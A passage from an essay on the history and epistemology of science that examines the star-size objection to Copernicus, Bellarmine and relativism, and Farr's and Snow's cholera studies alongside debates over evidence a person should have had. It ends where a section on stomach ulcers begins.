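true width = (apparent width / parallax) × radius of the earth's orbit

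Astronomers measure these angles in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) and arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute). The full moon is about 30 arcminutes wide. If a star appears 2 arcminutes wide and has a parallax of less than 1 arcminute, its true width is more than twice the radius of the earth's orbit, so the star is wider than the whole orbit.

In a letter of November 1589 to Christoph Rothmann, a German Copernican, Tycho put the stars at least 7,850,000 earth radii away. He calculated that a star of medium brightness, which appears 1 arcminute wide, must be 2,284 earth radii across (quoted in Graney 2023, *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?*). His arithmetic is right, because an object that appears 1 arcminute wide is 3,438 times as far away as it is wide, and 7,850,000 divided by 3,438 is about 2,283. Copernicus had put the radius of the earth's orbit at 1,142 earth radii, so the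 star would be exactly as wide as the orbit. At that distance, a star would appear to shift by 1 arcminute as the earth moved from one side of its orbit to the other, which was about the smallest shift Tycho could detect.

Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, works out the sizes of stars of different brightness, or "magnitude", from Tycho's measurements:

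| Magnitude | Apparent width | True width if the earth rests | True width if the earth moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (brightest) | 2 arcminutes | 0.8 suns | about 440 suns, or 2 earth orbits |
| Third | 1 arcminute 5 arcseconds | 0.4 suns | about 240 suns, or 1.1 earth orbits |
| Sixth (faintest) | 20 arcseconds | 0.1 suns | about 74 suns, or a third of an earth orbit |

If the earth does not move, we should expect no parallax, and the stars can lie just beyond Saturn and be of ordinary size. Tycho also thought the sun was about twenty times closer than it is, but correcting this mistake does not solve the Copernican's problem with star sizes. The formula gives a star's width as a multiple of the width of the earth's orbit, however large the orbit is.

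In 1614 Johann Locher, a student of the Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner, gave a short version of the argument. He wrote that the earth's orbit is too small to perceive in comparison with the sky, whereas even the faintest star is large enough to perceive, so every visible star must be larger than the orbit. Tycho's figures don't support so strong a conclusion. A star 20 arcseconds wide could be visible even though nobody could detect a shift of 1 arcminute, and such a star might be only a third as wide as the orbit, though still far wider than the sun.

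Rothmann accepted the giant stars and asked what was absurd about them, since an infinite God could make stars of any size. Tycho replied that everything else in nature, such as the human body, is well proportioned. Johannes Kepler, the leading Copernican of the next generation, also accepted giant stars. He thought they were dim, because together they filled about as much of the sky as the sun but gave far less light. A careful Copernican around 1610 therefore believed in a universe very different from ours, with one small, brilliant sun surrounded by enormous, faint stars.

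### What the telescope changed

Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through phases like the moon's, which showed that it circles the sun. This refuted the ancient system of Ptolemy, in which everything circles the earth. But Tycho had proposed a system in which the planets circle the sun while the sun, moon and stars circle a resting earth. It predicted the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's theory, so only observations of the stars could show which of the two was right.

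Galileo hoped that the telescope would also refute the star-size argument, because stars looked much smaller through it than to the naked eye. In the *Dialogue* he gave the faintest visible stars a width of five sixths of an arcsecond, or 1/2,160 of the sun's apparent width. If such a star is as big as the sun, it must be 2,160 times as far away. But a star at that distance would have a parallax of about 95 arcseconds and would appear to shift by more than 3 arcminutes over the year, which Tycho would have seen without a telescope. Graney (2021), in *Galileo between Jesuits*, shows that Galileo's characters raise this problem and never solve it. One of them suggests placing the stars five to twelve times farther away, but that makes even the faintest of them five to twelve times as wide as the sun.

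Galileo also had contrary evidence of his own. In 1617 he observed that Mizar, a star in the Great Bear, is really two stars 15 arcseconds apart, and measured their widths as 6 and 4 arcseconds. If both were the size of the sun, they would be 300 and 450 times as far away as the sun, and the earth's motion would shift them relative to each other by more than 7 arcminutes in half a year. They did not move apart. In the *Dialogue* Galileo wrote that a close pair like this might one day reveal the earth's motion, but he did not mention that he had already found one.

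The telescope made stars look smaller, but it also allowed astronomers to rule out smaller shifts. According to *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012), both figures fell by a similar factor, so the ratio in Tycho's formula hardly changed. Ingoli, a priest, had used the star-size argument against Galileo in 1616. The German astronomer Simon Marius had made a related point in 1614, concluding that stars with visible disks could not be as far away as Copernicus needed (translated in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, Graney 2009).

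### Riccioli's 126 arguments

The fullest case against Copernicus appeared in 1651, in the *Almagestum Novum* of Giovanni Battista Riccioli, an Italian Jesuit. He listed 49 arguments for the earth's motion and 77 against it, but he thought most of the arguments on both sides had good answers. Later writers were wrong to mock him for settling the question by counting. Only two of the 77 were religious, and he dismissed both. The few he considered unanswerable were all against Copernicus, and he gave the most space to the sizes of the stars.

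*Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) describes how carefully Riccioli measured the apparent sizes of stars. He and his colleague Francesco Maria Grimaldi drew Jupiter to scale, then looked back and forth between the drawing and each star in the telescope. They had other sharp-eyed observers make their own estimates, which agreed closely. They measured Sirius, the brightest star, at 18 arcseconds and Alcor, one of the faintest visible without a telescope, at a little over 4.

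Riccioli assumed that astronomers would have noticed a yearly shift of more than 10 arcseconds. In a chapter that Graney (2010) translated in *Further Argument Against the Motion of the Earth*, he concluded that if the earth moved, Sirius would have at least 44 times the volume of the earth's orbit, and Alcor at least 4 times. These figures are too high. If the total shift is 10 arcseconds, Sirius, at 18 arcseconds wide, is 1.8 times as wide as the orbit and has about 6 times its volume, while Alcor is less than half as wide as the orbit. Graney notes that Riccioli's tables often confuse radii with diameters. But even on the corrected figures, Alcor is about a hundred times as wide as the sun, so Riccioli still had a strong objection to a moving earth.

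His other main argument concerned the daily rotation. The top of a tower is farther from the earth's axis than its foot, so on a turning earth it moves east slightly faster, and a ball dropped from it should land slightly to the east. Galileo's ship does not refute this, because the top and foot of the tower move at slightly different speeds. By the modern formula in *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2010), a ball dropped from a 100-metre tower in Bologna, where Riccioli did his experiments, would land 1.6 cm to the east. Isaac Newton suggested a similar test in 1679, and Robert Hooke tried it without success. Ferdinand Reich got a clear result in 1831 by dropping objects down a German mine shaft.

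Riccioli argued that if the earth rotated, a cannonball fired north would drift east, and gunners would have noticed. He believed that the best of them could put a shot down the muzzle of an enemy's gun. If they could not, the fact that they had not reported a drift was no evidence against it.

Riccioli also tested Galileo's suggestion in the *Dialogue* that a falling stone really moves at constant speed round a circle through the top of the tower and the centre of the earth. The stone would then accelerate towards the ground at only about 3 cm per second every second and take 77 seconds to fall 100 metres, whereas a real stone takes under 5 seconds. Riccioli measured the acceleration of falling bodies to within about 2 per cent of the modern value. His measurements refuted Galileo's theory, but they left open whether a better theory might explain how things fall on a moving earth, and nobody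 had one until Newton.

### How strong the case was

Maurice Finocchiaro, a philosopher who has written widely on Galileo, thinks Graney makes too much of these arguments. In *Reply to Chris Graney, Letter to the Editor* (Finocchiaro 2017), he agrees that it is a myth that only dogmatism and religion held back the Copernican theory. But he says Graney replaces it with the opposite myth, that the scientific arguments clearly favoured a resting earth until the second half of the seventeenth century.

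The word "clearly" seems too strong. Tycho's formula shows that if the earth moves and the measurements are right, the stars are giants. How much this counts against Copernicus depends on how unlikely giant stars are to begin with. Tycho thought they were absurd and Kepler did not, but nobody had an independent way of knowing how big stars ought to be.

A resting earth also had the strange consequence that the whole sky had to turn once a day. The stars, at the distance Tycho gave them, would travel more than 6,000 km every second. Some astronomers, including Tycho's former assistant Longomontanus, therefore let the earth turn daily but denied that it circled the sun. Riccioli argued that giant stars were harder to believe in than fast ones, but he unfairly compared the volume of Sirius, 44 times that of the earth's orbit, with the length of the stars' daily path, about 17 times the circumference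 of the orbit on Ptolemy's figures. Volume increases with the cube of width, so on Riccioli's own numbers Sirius was only three and a half times as wide as the orbit, a smaller disproportion than that of the daily path.

Religion may also have mattered more to Riccioli than his list suggests. His chapter on the stars ends by quoting the Bible, and the historian John Heilbron thinks Riccioli's opposition to Copernicus ultimately rested on faith. If so, his evidence could have justified his belief even though it was not his main reason for holding it.

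In the first half of the seventeenth century, a well-informed astronomer could reasonably believe that the earth did not move. He could also reasonably side with Kepler, since the evidence did not settle the question.

### How the objection dissolved

The measurements were good, but they were of disks produced by the telescope, not of the stars themselves. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through a small opening, so even a single point of light makes a small round disk in a telescope. Brighter stars show larger disks because more of the faint outer edge is bright enough to see. George Airy worked out the theory in 1835 (Graney and Grayson 2010, *On the telescopic disks of stars*). Riccioli's telescope probably had an opening half an inch across. By Airy's formula, a bright star seen through an opening that size should show a disk about 16 arcseconds wide, and Riccioli measured 18.

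Evidence that the disks were false came long before this explanation. In 1659 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens reported that stars shrank to points when he looked at them through smoked glass. A few years later Johannes Hevelius published observations by Jeremiah Horrocks, an English astronomer who had watched the moon pass in front of the Pleiades. Each star vanished instantly, but a star 4 arcseconds wide should have taken about 8 seconds to disappear, since the moon moves about half an arcsecond across the sky every second. In 1674 Hooke reported that he had seen a star by day as a tiny white point, and used this to answer Riccioli. Opinion changed gradually. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, rejected Huygens's result because he had seen a sharp disk on Sirius, and a leading French astronomer still defended the disks in 1717.

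Tycho could have found his mistake about the width of stars without a telescope. The moon sometimes covers Aldebaran, a first-magnitude star. If Aldebaran were 2 arcminutes wide, it would take about four minutes to disappear, but it vanishes instantly at the moon's dark edge. Galileo complained that earlier astronomers should have realized that glare makes bright objects look wider, because Venus looks small by day and like a great torch at night. The evidence was available, but most people would not have thought to look for it unless they already doubted that stars had a visible width.

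Removing the star-size objection did not prove that the earth moves, but an astronomer who had read Huygens, Horrocks and Hooke by the mid-1670s had lost his best reason for disbelief and could reasonably have suspended judgement. The decisive change came in 1687, when Newton's *Principia* explained the motions of the planets by the same gravity that makes stones fall. Under this theory, the much heavier sun could not circle the earth. According to the historian Owen Gingerich, Newton's theory persuaded astronomers well before anyone had directly observed the earth's motion.

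Direct evidence came in the 1720s, when the English astronomer James Bradley was looking for parallax. He found that stars shift by about 20 arcseconds to either side of their average position every year, but in the wrong direction for parallax and by the same amount whatever their distance. In 1729 Bradley explained this shift, now called *aberration*, as the combined effect of the earth's motion and the speed of light. A telescope on a moving earth must tilt slightly forward to catch a star's light, much as someone walking through rain tilts an umbrella. The earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which gives a tilt of about 20 arcseconds. Aberration has no natural explanation if the earth is at rest. Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of a star in 1838, and it was only about a third of an arcsecond.

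Within a few years of 1687, astronomers who could follow Newton's argument could no longer reasonably disbelieve that the earth moves. After 1729, no well-informed astronomer could. People who knew of neither Newton nor Bradley could reasonably go on disbelieving it until teachers and books they had reason to trust told them otherwise.

### Cardinal Bellarmine and the relativists

In 1616 the Catholic Church declared the theory that the earth moves false and contrary to Scripture. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, one of its leading theologians, warned Galileo against it. Philosophers have made their dispute the standard test of *epistemic relativism*, the view that justification depends on a community's own standards and that no set of standards is correct in itself. Winch's view of the Azande comes close to this position.

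In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Rorty asked whether we can call Bellarmine's appeal to the Bible "illogical or unscientific", and answered that we cannot do so from neutral ground. He argued that the rule that Scripture has no bearing on astronomy was not yet established, and that people came to accept it partly because Galileo's side won. In his view, if we now condemn Bellarmine, we are only applying the winners' standards.

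A relativist can support this with an argument about circularity. Suppose Galileo trusts observation on questions about the heavens and Bellarmine trusts revelation. Each can defend his standard only by relying on it. Neither can therefore show that his standard is correct, and the relativist concludes that neither standard is correct.

Paul Boghossian replied in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that everyone has to rely on some standards before defending any, and that people are entitled to rely on their own unless they find good reason to doubt them. He also denied that Bellarmine's standards were fundamentally different from Galileo's. Bellarmine trusted his eyes to tell him whether it was day and to read the Bible, and he reasoned from past experience as everyone does. He and Galileo disagreed about whether the Bible was a reliable source on astronomy, a question that evidence can help to answer.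 If Bellarmine had no reason for treating the heavens differently from everything else, his standards were arbitrary.

Boghossian also argued that relativism undermines itself. A relativist says that no claim about what evidence justifies is simply true. But a community's standards are more general claims of the same kind, so they aren't true either. It is then hard to see why anyone should care what they permit.

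Bellarmine's writings support Boghossian's second point. In a letter of April 1615 he said that if someone truly demonstrated the earth's motion, the Church would have to reinterpret the biblical passages that seemed to contradict it. He doubted that such a demonstration existed, and thought that in cases of doubt one should keep to the traditional reading. Decades earlier he had told his students that the true meaning of Scripture cannot conflict with any other truth. He and Galileo therefore agreed that good enough evidence outweighs a literal reading, but disagreed about whether Galileo had such evidence.

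Galán Vélez (2024), in *El miedo al constructivismo*, largely accepts Boghossian's criticism of relativism but thinks Boghossian misreads Bellarmine by neglecting the historical context. That context makes it possible to defend Bellarmine without relativism, because we can judge everyone by whether their beliefs fit the evidence available to them. In 1616 Tycho's system fitted the observations of the planets as well as Copernicus's did, and did not need giant stars. This standard therefore allowed people to disbelieve in the earth's motion at the time, though it requires us to believe in it given the evidence we have now.

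This standard leaves open how strong a demonstration had to be, and Galileo and Bellarmine answered that question differently. A cautious relativist may cite this in reply, but it shows only that more than one response to the evidence was reasonable in 1616. By 1729 it was no longer reasonable for anyone who knew the evidence to disbelieve that the earth moves, whatever their community thought.

The defence works better for Bellarmine's doubt about the earth's motion than for his reading of the Bible. Augustine, Aquinas and Calvin had all discussed why Genesis calls the moon one of the two "great lights", although astronomers had shown that many stars were larger. They answered that the Bible describes the sky as it looks. Bellarmine therefore knew a tradition of reading such passages this way. He could say that the size of the stars was proven and the earth's motion was not, but the precedent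 still weakened the biblical case for a resting earth.

It is also unclear how much astronomy influenced Bellarmine. Ingoli, whom Galileo thought influential in the decision of 1616, had used the star-size argument. Bellarmine could have heard it from Jesuit astronomers such as Scheiner, but Graney says historians have yet to establish whether he did. If he relied on experts who thought the evidence was against Copernicus, their testimony gave him good reason to doubt the theory, even if he could not have done the geometry himself.

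None of this justified stopping the inquiry. Good evidence against a theory is a reason to disbelieve it, but not a reason to believe that nobody will ever find evidence for it. George Coyne, a Jesuit astronomer who directed the Vatican Observatory, thought Bellarmine was convinced that nobody ever would. Coyne pointed out that the warning of 1616 forbade Galileo to look for the demonstration Bellarmine had asked for. The historian David Wootton judges Bellarmine more kindly, saying he did not want to ban discussion and was prepared to accept a proof.

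The Church eventually applied Bellarmine's rule. In 1757 Pietro Lazzari, a Jesuit who advised the Inquisition, argued that the Church's Index of Forbidden Books should no longer include a general ban on works teaching that the earth moves. He said that the ban had been prudent in 1616, when excellent astronomers rejected the theory and nobody could prove it, but that the evidence since Newton had removed the reasons for the ban. Lazzari prevailed, and the Church lifted the general ban.

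## Cholera blamed on bad air

Opinion about cholera changed within twenty years, while the evidence that the earth moves took more than a century to build up. William Farr, who compiled England's death statistics, published what he believed about cholera at each stage, so we can use his reports to ask when a justified belief stops being justified.

### Farr and the theory of bad air

Cholera causes violent diarrhoea and can kill within a day. It reached England in 1831 and returned in 1848. The General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, an extract from Farr's 1852 report, reports 53,293 cholera deaths in England in 1849.

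Most doctors blamed epidemics on *miasma*, air fouled by decaying matter. *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001) reconstructs Farr's chemical version of this theory. Farr thought each epidemic disease was caused by its own organic but lifeless substance, which multiplied in the victim's blood by something like fermentation. He called the substance behind cholera *cholerine*. He believed most such substances entered through the lungs, so he could explain why epidemics were worst in slums, prisons and squalid ports, where breath, sweat and rotting waste filled the air.

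His figures seemed to support him. Four-fifths of the cholera deaths in 1849 occurred in districts that held two-fifths of the population, so people there died at six times the rate of everyone else. Within London, Farr grouped the districts by their average height above the high-water mark of the Thames and found that mortality fell steadily with height. He expressed this as a formula:

C = C′(e′ + a) / (e + a)

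C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two districts, e and e′ are the districts' heights in feet, and a is a constant, 12.8. In effect, Farr measured height from a level 12.8 feet below high water, and mortality halved whenever that height doubled.

| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000, predicted | Deaths per 10,000, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
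| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

To work out the figure for 10 feet, start from the predicted 174 deaths at the high-water mark:

C = 174 × (0 + 12.8) / (10 + 12.8) = 97.7

Farr printed 99. Starting from the observed 177 does give 99, but it also gives 36 instead of 34 at 50 feet. These differences probably come from rounding and the choice of starting point, and are too small to matter. The formula is noticeably wrong only at 30 feet, where it misses 12 deaths per 10,000 people. Farr had only two numbers to adjust, the constant and one district's mortality, so matching eight groups this closely was impressive.

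Farr had expected this pattern because of the miasma theory. Foul air should be thickest beside the filthy mud of the river and thinner higher up the valley. Other people's results then seemed to confirm his law. At Farr's request, William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer, grouped the city's districts by height. *Law of Cholera*, a journal note of 1854, reported that Duncan found a clear relation between height and mortality, though it doesn't say that he got the same formula. In March 1855 *Results of the Cholera in 1854* reported that the relation had held again in the latest epidemic. A life insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 to insure someone living below 20 feet for £1,000 and only £2 for someone above 100 feet.

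### Why a false theory fitted so well

Low-lying districts of London also drank dirtier water. Farr knew this from comparing the areas that different water companies served. The areas with the highest mortality lay lowest and also took their water from farthest down the Thames, below most of the sewers. The death rate would therefore fall with height almost exactly the same way whether cholera spread through drinking water or bad air. By Bayes's rule, the elevation law was evidence against any theory that cholera strikes regardless of place, but it hardly changed the odds between air and water.

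Separating the effects of height and water quality required places where the two did not go together. John Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthetics, described several in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). Brixton, 56 feet above high water, lost 55 people in every 10,000 to cholera in 1849, while Farr's formula, based on height, gives about 32. Many districts north of the river, at less than half Brixton's height, lost fewer than about 18 in 10,000, where the formula gives at least 54. The Queen's Prison, Bethlehem Hospital and Horsemonger Lane Gaol stood on very low ground with cholera all round them, but they had deep wells and almost entirely escaped. Farr's table could show a close fit because he averaged districts together, which hid exceptions like these.

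Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's figures for London's 38 districts with a statistical method that estimates the effects of several factors at once. Of eight factors, they found that elevation, water supply and the poor rate (a local tax that paid for poor relief) each had an effect of its own. They concluded that water supply most deserved further study because of the size of its effect, and that the method would have changed Farr's mind. However, the method did not exist in 1852, and it would not have shown whether dirty water killed people who drank it or people who breathed its vapour.

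*Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* argues that miasma theory also shaped the data, because officials recorded only what its believers thought important until Farr added victims' water supply in 1853. This is too strong, since Farr's 1852 report had already compared water companies. However, he lacked two groups to compare who lived in similar conditions but drank different water.

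### Snow's evidence

Snow had worked out his theory in 1849 from the symptoms. Most epidemic diseases begin with fever or general illness, but cholera begins in the gut. He inferred that the patient must swallow the poison, that it multiplies in the intestines, and that the patient's discharges carry it into other people's food and water. Eyler notes that Snow turned to epidemiology to find evidence for a conclusion he had already reached.

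Snow's most famous investigation began when cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho on the night of 31 August 1854. More than 500 people died within ten days. Brody, Rip and colleagues point out in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* that Snow went straight to the water supply because he already had his hypothesis. He inquired into 83 early deaths and found that 73 had occurred in the area the Broad Street pump served. He learned that 61 of these victims drank its water and six did not, and he could get no information about the other six. The remaining ten victims lived nearer another pump, but eight of them either came from families who preferred Broad Street water or went to school near the Broad Street pump.

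These figures alone prove little. If nine in ten people in the neighbourhood used the pump, about nine in ten of the dead would have used it even if the water were harmless. Snow did not know how many healthy people drank the water or how many people lived in each house. Shiode, Shiode and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality rates and the space-time patterns of John Snow's cholera epidemic*, have since estimated the number of residents from historical documents.

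John Snow had better evidence from groups that lived in the same streets but drank different water. Only five of the 535 inmates of the local workhouse, which had its own well, died of cholera. If they had died at the same rate as people in the surrounding streets, the toll would have been more than a hundred. None of the 70 or so men at a Broad Street brewery died, and their employer believed they drank only beer. At a nearby factory that kept two tubs of pump water for its 200 workers, 18 died. A widow in Hampstead, miles away, had a bottle of the pump water brought by cart because she liked it. She died, and so did a niece who had drunk it on a visit, although there was no other cholera where either lived.

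The outbreak had already declined by the time the parish removed the pump handle on 8 September, though people often credit Snow with ending it by having the handle removed. New attacks had fallen from 143 on 1 September to 12 that day, partly because most residents had fled. Snow wrote that nobody could tell whether the water was still dangerous by then. An engineer found no crack in the well through which sewage could enter, but a later parish inquiry suggested that water used to wash a sick baby's nappies had got in.

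Snow's larger study compared deaths among the customers of two water companies. In much of south London both companies had laid pipes down the same streets, so neighbours often had different suppliers. In 1849 both drew their water from the Thames in central London. By 1854 the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still pumped at Battersea. Snow went from door to door to learn which company supplied each house where someone had died. He then divided the deaths by the number of houses on each company's books, 40,046 for Southwark and Vauxhall and 26,107 for Lambeth.

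| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall: deaths | per 10,000 houses | Lambeth: deaths | per 10,000 houses | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 weeks | 286 | 71 | 14 | 5 | 13 to 14 |
| First 7 weeks | 1,263 | 315 | 98 | 38 | 8.4 |
| Next 7 weeks | 2,353 | 588 | 302 | 116 | 5.1 |

Snow gave the first ratio as 14 because he divided the rounded rates. He expected the gap to narrow, since people who caught cholera from the water would infect others whose own water was clean. For the last period he relied on local registrars, who could not determine the water supply in 795 further cases.

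### Parkes's objections

Edmund Parkes, a doctor who had investigated London's first cases in 1848 for the Board of Health, reviewed Snow's book. He was not convinced by the evidence about the Broad Street pump, since wells were so common in London that almost any outbreak would have had one near its centre. He also saw that Snow's main comparison covered all the customers of each company, not just those in the mixed streets, and that the areas they lived in differed in elevation, income and housing.

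In Snow's tables, 738 of the 1,263 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses in the first seven weeks occurred in areas that the Lambeth Company did not serve. In the areas that both companies served, there were 525 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 94 in Lambeth houses. That difference looks striking, but Snow did not know how many houses or people each company supplied there, so he could not turn these deaths into rates.

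Another of Snow's comparisons partly answers Parkes. Between 1849 and 1854, cholera deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 in the areas supplied only by the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, and fell from 3,905 to 2,547 in the areas supplied by both that company and the Lambeth Company. The Lambeth Company's water changed during those five years, while the height of the ground and the quality of the housing probably changed little.

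In 1864 Parkes recalled other reasons for doubt. In 1832 men had tasted and drunk the discharges of cholera patients without harm. People who dissected the dead, washed the linen of the sick or removed excrement in India were not especially affected. This was reasonable evidence against Snow, though weaker than Parkes thought. If one person in ten who swallows the poison falls ill, five volunteers have a 59 per cent chance of all staying well. Parkes also complained, unfairly, that Snow thought cholera spread only through water. Snow's book describes how it also passes between people who share crowded rooms, and from unwashed clothes. He did deny that anyone caught it by breathing.

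Most of Snow's colleagues accepted his figures and fitted them into the older theory. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) quotes the official committee on the 1854 epidemic, which thought the infection could probably grow in either air or water, and that the two were often equally foul.

### How Farr changed his mind

Farr, in *Report on the mortality of cholera in England, 1848-49* (1852), reviewed eight theories of the disease. He called Snow's "in many respects the most important theory that has yet been propounded" and quoted from it at length. He left open whether cholerine spread through air, water, contact or all of these. But he treated the Thames mainly as a source of bad air, and used estimates of how much water evaporated from it to argue that its warm surface gave off tainted vapour over the city at night.

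When cholera returned in 1853, Farr asked every water company where it got its water and whether it had changed its source since the last epidemic. He learned that the Lambeth Company had. He began publishing deaths by water supply, gave Snow unpublished records, and ordered registrars in south London to record the water company for each cholera death. In his report on the epidemic he concluded that cholerine, where it was most fatal, spread largely through water. Yet he still thought it entered the body mainly through the lungs, because piped water gave off vapour from cisterns, taps and drains in every room.

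Early in the 1866 epidemic, Farr noticed that deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company, and he pressed for an inquiry. Investigators found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir at Old Ford contaminated by sewage from West Ham. Deaths in its area rose and fell in a different pattern from those elsewhere, and dropped suddenly after the company changed its supply. Farr now estimated that personal contact, air and sewer vapour together might account for up to five deaths in every 10,000 people across London, and water for nearly all the rest.

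Farr changed his mind partly because a poison that multiplied in the gut had become easier to believe in than it was in 1849. By the 1860s he was citing Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation and reports of particles in the discharges of cholera patients. He never accepted Snow's view that the elevation law was a coincidence, and kept a modified version of it in both later reports. The pattern was real, but he was wrong about its cause.

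### Evidence a person should have had

Farr looked for evidence against his own belief, but many doctors did not. Epistemologists disagree about whether evidence that a person should have, but doesn't, can make a belief like theirs unjustified. Philosophers who think so call this *normative defeat*.

Sanford Goldberg is its best-known defender. In *Should have known* (2017), he argues that a person should have known something they don't know if other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations that only this knowledge could satisfy. This can be so even if the person's evidence gives no hint of it. Mona Simion's chapter *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, in her book *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), explains how he applies the idea to justification. Someone who meets every requirement in a job advertisement can still lose the job by wearing flip-flops to the interview, because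 employers have general expectations that advertisements don't mention. Similarly, a doctor's belief may be prima facie justified because it comes from a reliable process and fits the doctor's other beliefs. But if the doctor has not kept up with medical research, as everyone expects doctors to do, the belief is not justified ultima facie.

Evidentialists reply that only evidence a person possesses counts, as Feldman and Conee said of the physicist who missed an objection to his theory. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes their statement that "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions." Feldman regards whether to gather more evidence as a practical or moral question. *Against normative defeat* (2021) also rejects Goldberg's idea and observes that supporters of that idea typically rely on intuitions about everyday cases.

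Simion thinks both sides are wrong. Against Goldberg, she imagines a society whose members don't share information about sexual assault, or routinely distrust people who report it. If social expectations set the standards for belief, nobody there does anything epistemically wrong by ignoring a victim's word. She also compares two detectives. Greg barely searches the crime scene and finds nothing, while Dave finds conclusive evidence against his friend the butler and still doesn't believe it. Both fall short of what people expect of a detective, so Goldberg's view doesn't explain why Dave's failure is different in kind from Greg's.

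Simion argues against Feldman with the example of Mary, whose husband works late, comes home smelling of floral perfume and keeps having coffee with a colleague called Alice. Mary never wonders whether he is having an affair. Simion says that Mary may be doing nothing morally wrong by trusting him, but her belief that he is faithful is still unjustified. An evidentialist can agree, because Mary has the evidence. The two sides disagree only about people who never come across such evidence.

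Simion holds that our minds have the function of producing knowledge, and that a mind malfunctions when it fails to take in easily available evidence, just as lungs malfunction when they take in too little oxygen from air that has plenty. *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* (Simion, 2024) defines evidence as facts that a person is in a position to know and that make a claim more probable for that person. Whether a fact is available depends on what people of that kind could easily take in, so laziness or discomfort does not excuse missing it. Flores, in *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, adds that availability also depends on a person's role, so new medical findings are available to doctors but not to the general public. Flores also says that people whose sources are full of misinformation may be justified in rejecting good evidence, because the fault lies in their environment.

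Critics may think that Simion asks too much, since nobody can attend to everything. *Epistemic Oughts of Attention* sets out this objection and replies that what we ought to believe is not limited to what we can manage, and that we have sufficient evidence for fewer things than the objection assumes. Saint-Croix (2025), in *Resistance to Evidence*, welcomes the book as a corrective to the habit of dismissing conspiracy theorists as irrational or dull. Flores doubts that the mind's function is simply to produce knowledge, since it may have evolved partly to produce comforting or socially useful errors. Flores also objects that Simion concentrates on evidence people fail to take in, when many people take it in and then explain it away.

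### Farr in 1852 and 1855, and a doctor after 1866

By 1852 Farr had read Snow's work, examined the water supply himself and reported evidence on both sides. That was all anyone could expect of a national statistician, so Goldberg would not fault him for missing evidence. He was also not resisting evidence in Simion's sense. The comparison that later moved him was impossible in 1849, when both south London companies drew sewage-polluted water from the same stretch of river. Evidentialists ask only how well his belief fitted the evidence he had. The elevation law gave him little reason to prefer air to water, and some of Snow's examples, such as the houses with deep wells, favoured water. He preferred air mainly because of what medicine already taught about other epidemics. This justified leaning towards miasma but not certainty, and Farr was not certain.

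By 1855 Farr had the south London figures, which he had helped to collect, so the dispute about missing evidence does not affect him. The figures showed that neighbours in the same street, who breathed the same outdoor air, faced different risks depending on their water company. Farr could no longer reasonably believe that vapour from the river was the main cause, and he stopped saying so. He now suggested that people breathed in the poison from their own cisterns. This fitted the figures, because each house would then have its own vapour, but it fitted the case of the Hampstead widow much less well, since a single bottle of water gives off very little. It would have been more reasonable to suspend judgement on whether people drank the poison or breathed it in than to favour breathing.

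Farr's cistern theory is also the kind of case Flores has in mind, in which someone receives the evidence and reinterprets it to save an older belief. Explaining evidence away is not always a fault, and Farr seems not to have been merely defending himself, because he kept collecting figures that could prove him wrong and changed his mind when they did.

Eyler reports that most of London's medical officers of health still doubted that water spread cholera when the 1866 epidemic began. Suppose one of them read Farr's report on the epidemic and went on denying that water spread cholera, with no good reply to the evidence from Old Ford. This belief is unjustified on all three accounts, because the officer now had the evidence against it.

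The accounts disagree about a doctor who never read the report. For Feldman and Conee, the doctor's belief is as justified as it was in 1865, and only the failure to read deserves criticism. Simion would call the belief unjustified as soon as doctors could easily have learned of the findings. Goldberg would probably agree, but his reason is less secure, because colleagues may not have expected a doctor to accept the water theory if most of the profession still doubted it. How far agreement within a profession can justify its members' beliefs is a separate question. Goldberg can answer that patients' expectations count too, and that a patient in east London could legitimately expect a doctor to know what had killed the neighbours.

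Simion and Goldberg seem right about such a doctor, at least after 1868, when the *Lancet* wrote that Farr had made the water theory "irresistible". Patients act on their doctor's beliefs, and a standard that lets doctors keep a belief justified by not reading is too easy to meet. But it would be unfair to hold a labourer in Poplar to the stricter standard, since labourers had no duty to read official reports and little chance to. Even for doctors the change was gradual, because one in a remote town might reasonably have learned of Old Ford a year or two later than one in London. Goldman's difficulty over what was "available" to people in pre-scientific cultures therefore arises here too, over smaller differences in time and place.

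Doctors also did not need to settle the question before acting. In 1852, while he still blamed the air, Farr wrote that the risk of drinking diluted sewage was "too tremendous to be incurred" by two and a half million people who could have clean water instead. Someone who thought Snow's theory was probably false could still see that it might be true and that boiling the water took little effort.

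## Stomach ulcers blamed on stress and acid

In 1866, a London doctor who denied that water spread cholera could have pointed out that most of his colleagues doubted it too. A more recent medical error makes it easier to judge how much such agreement supports a belief.

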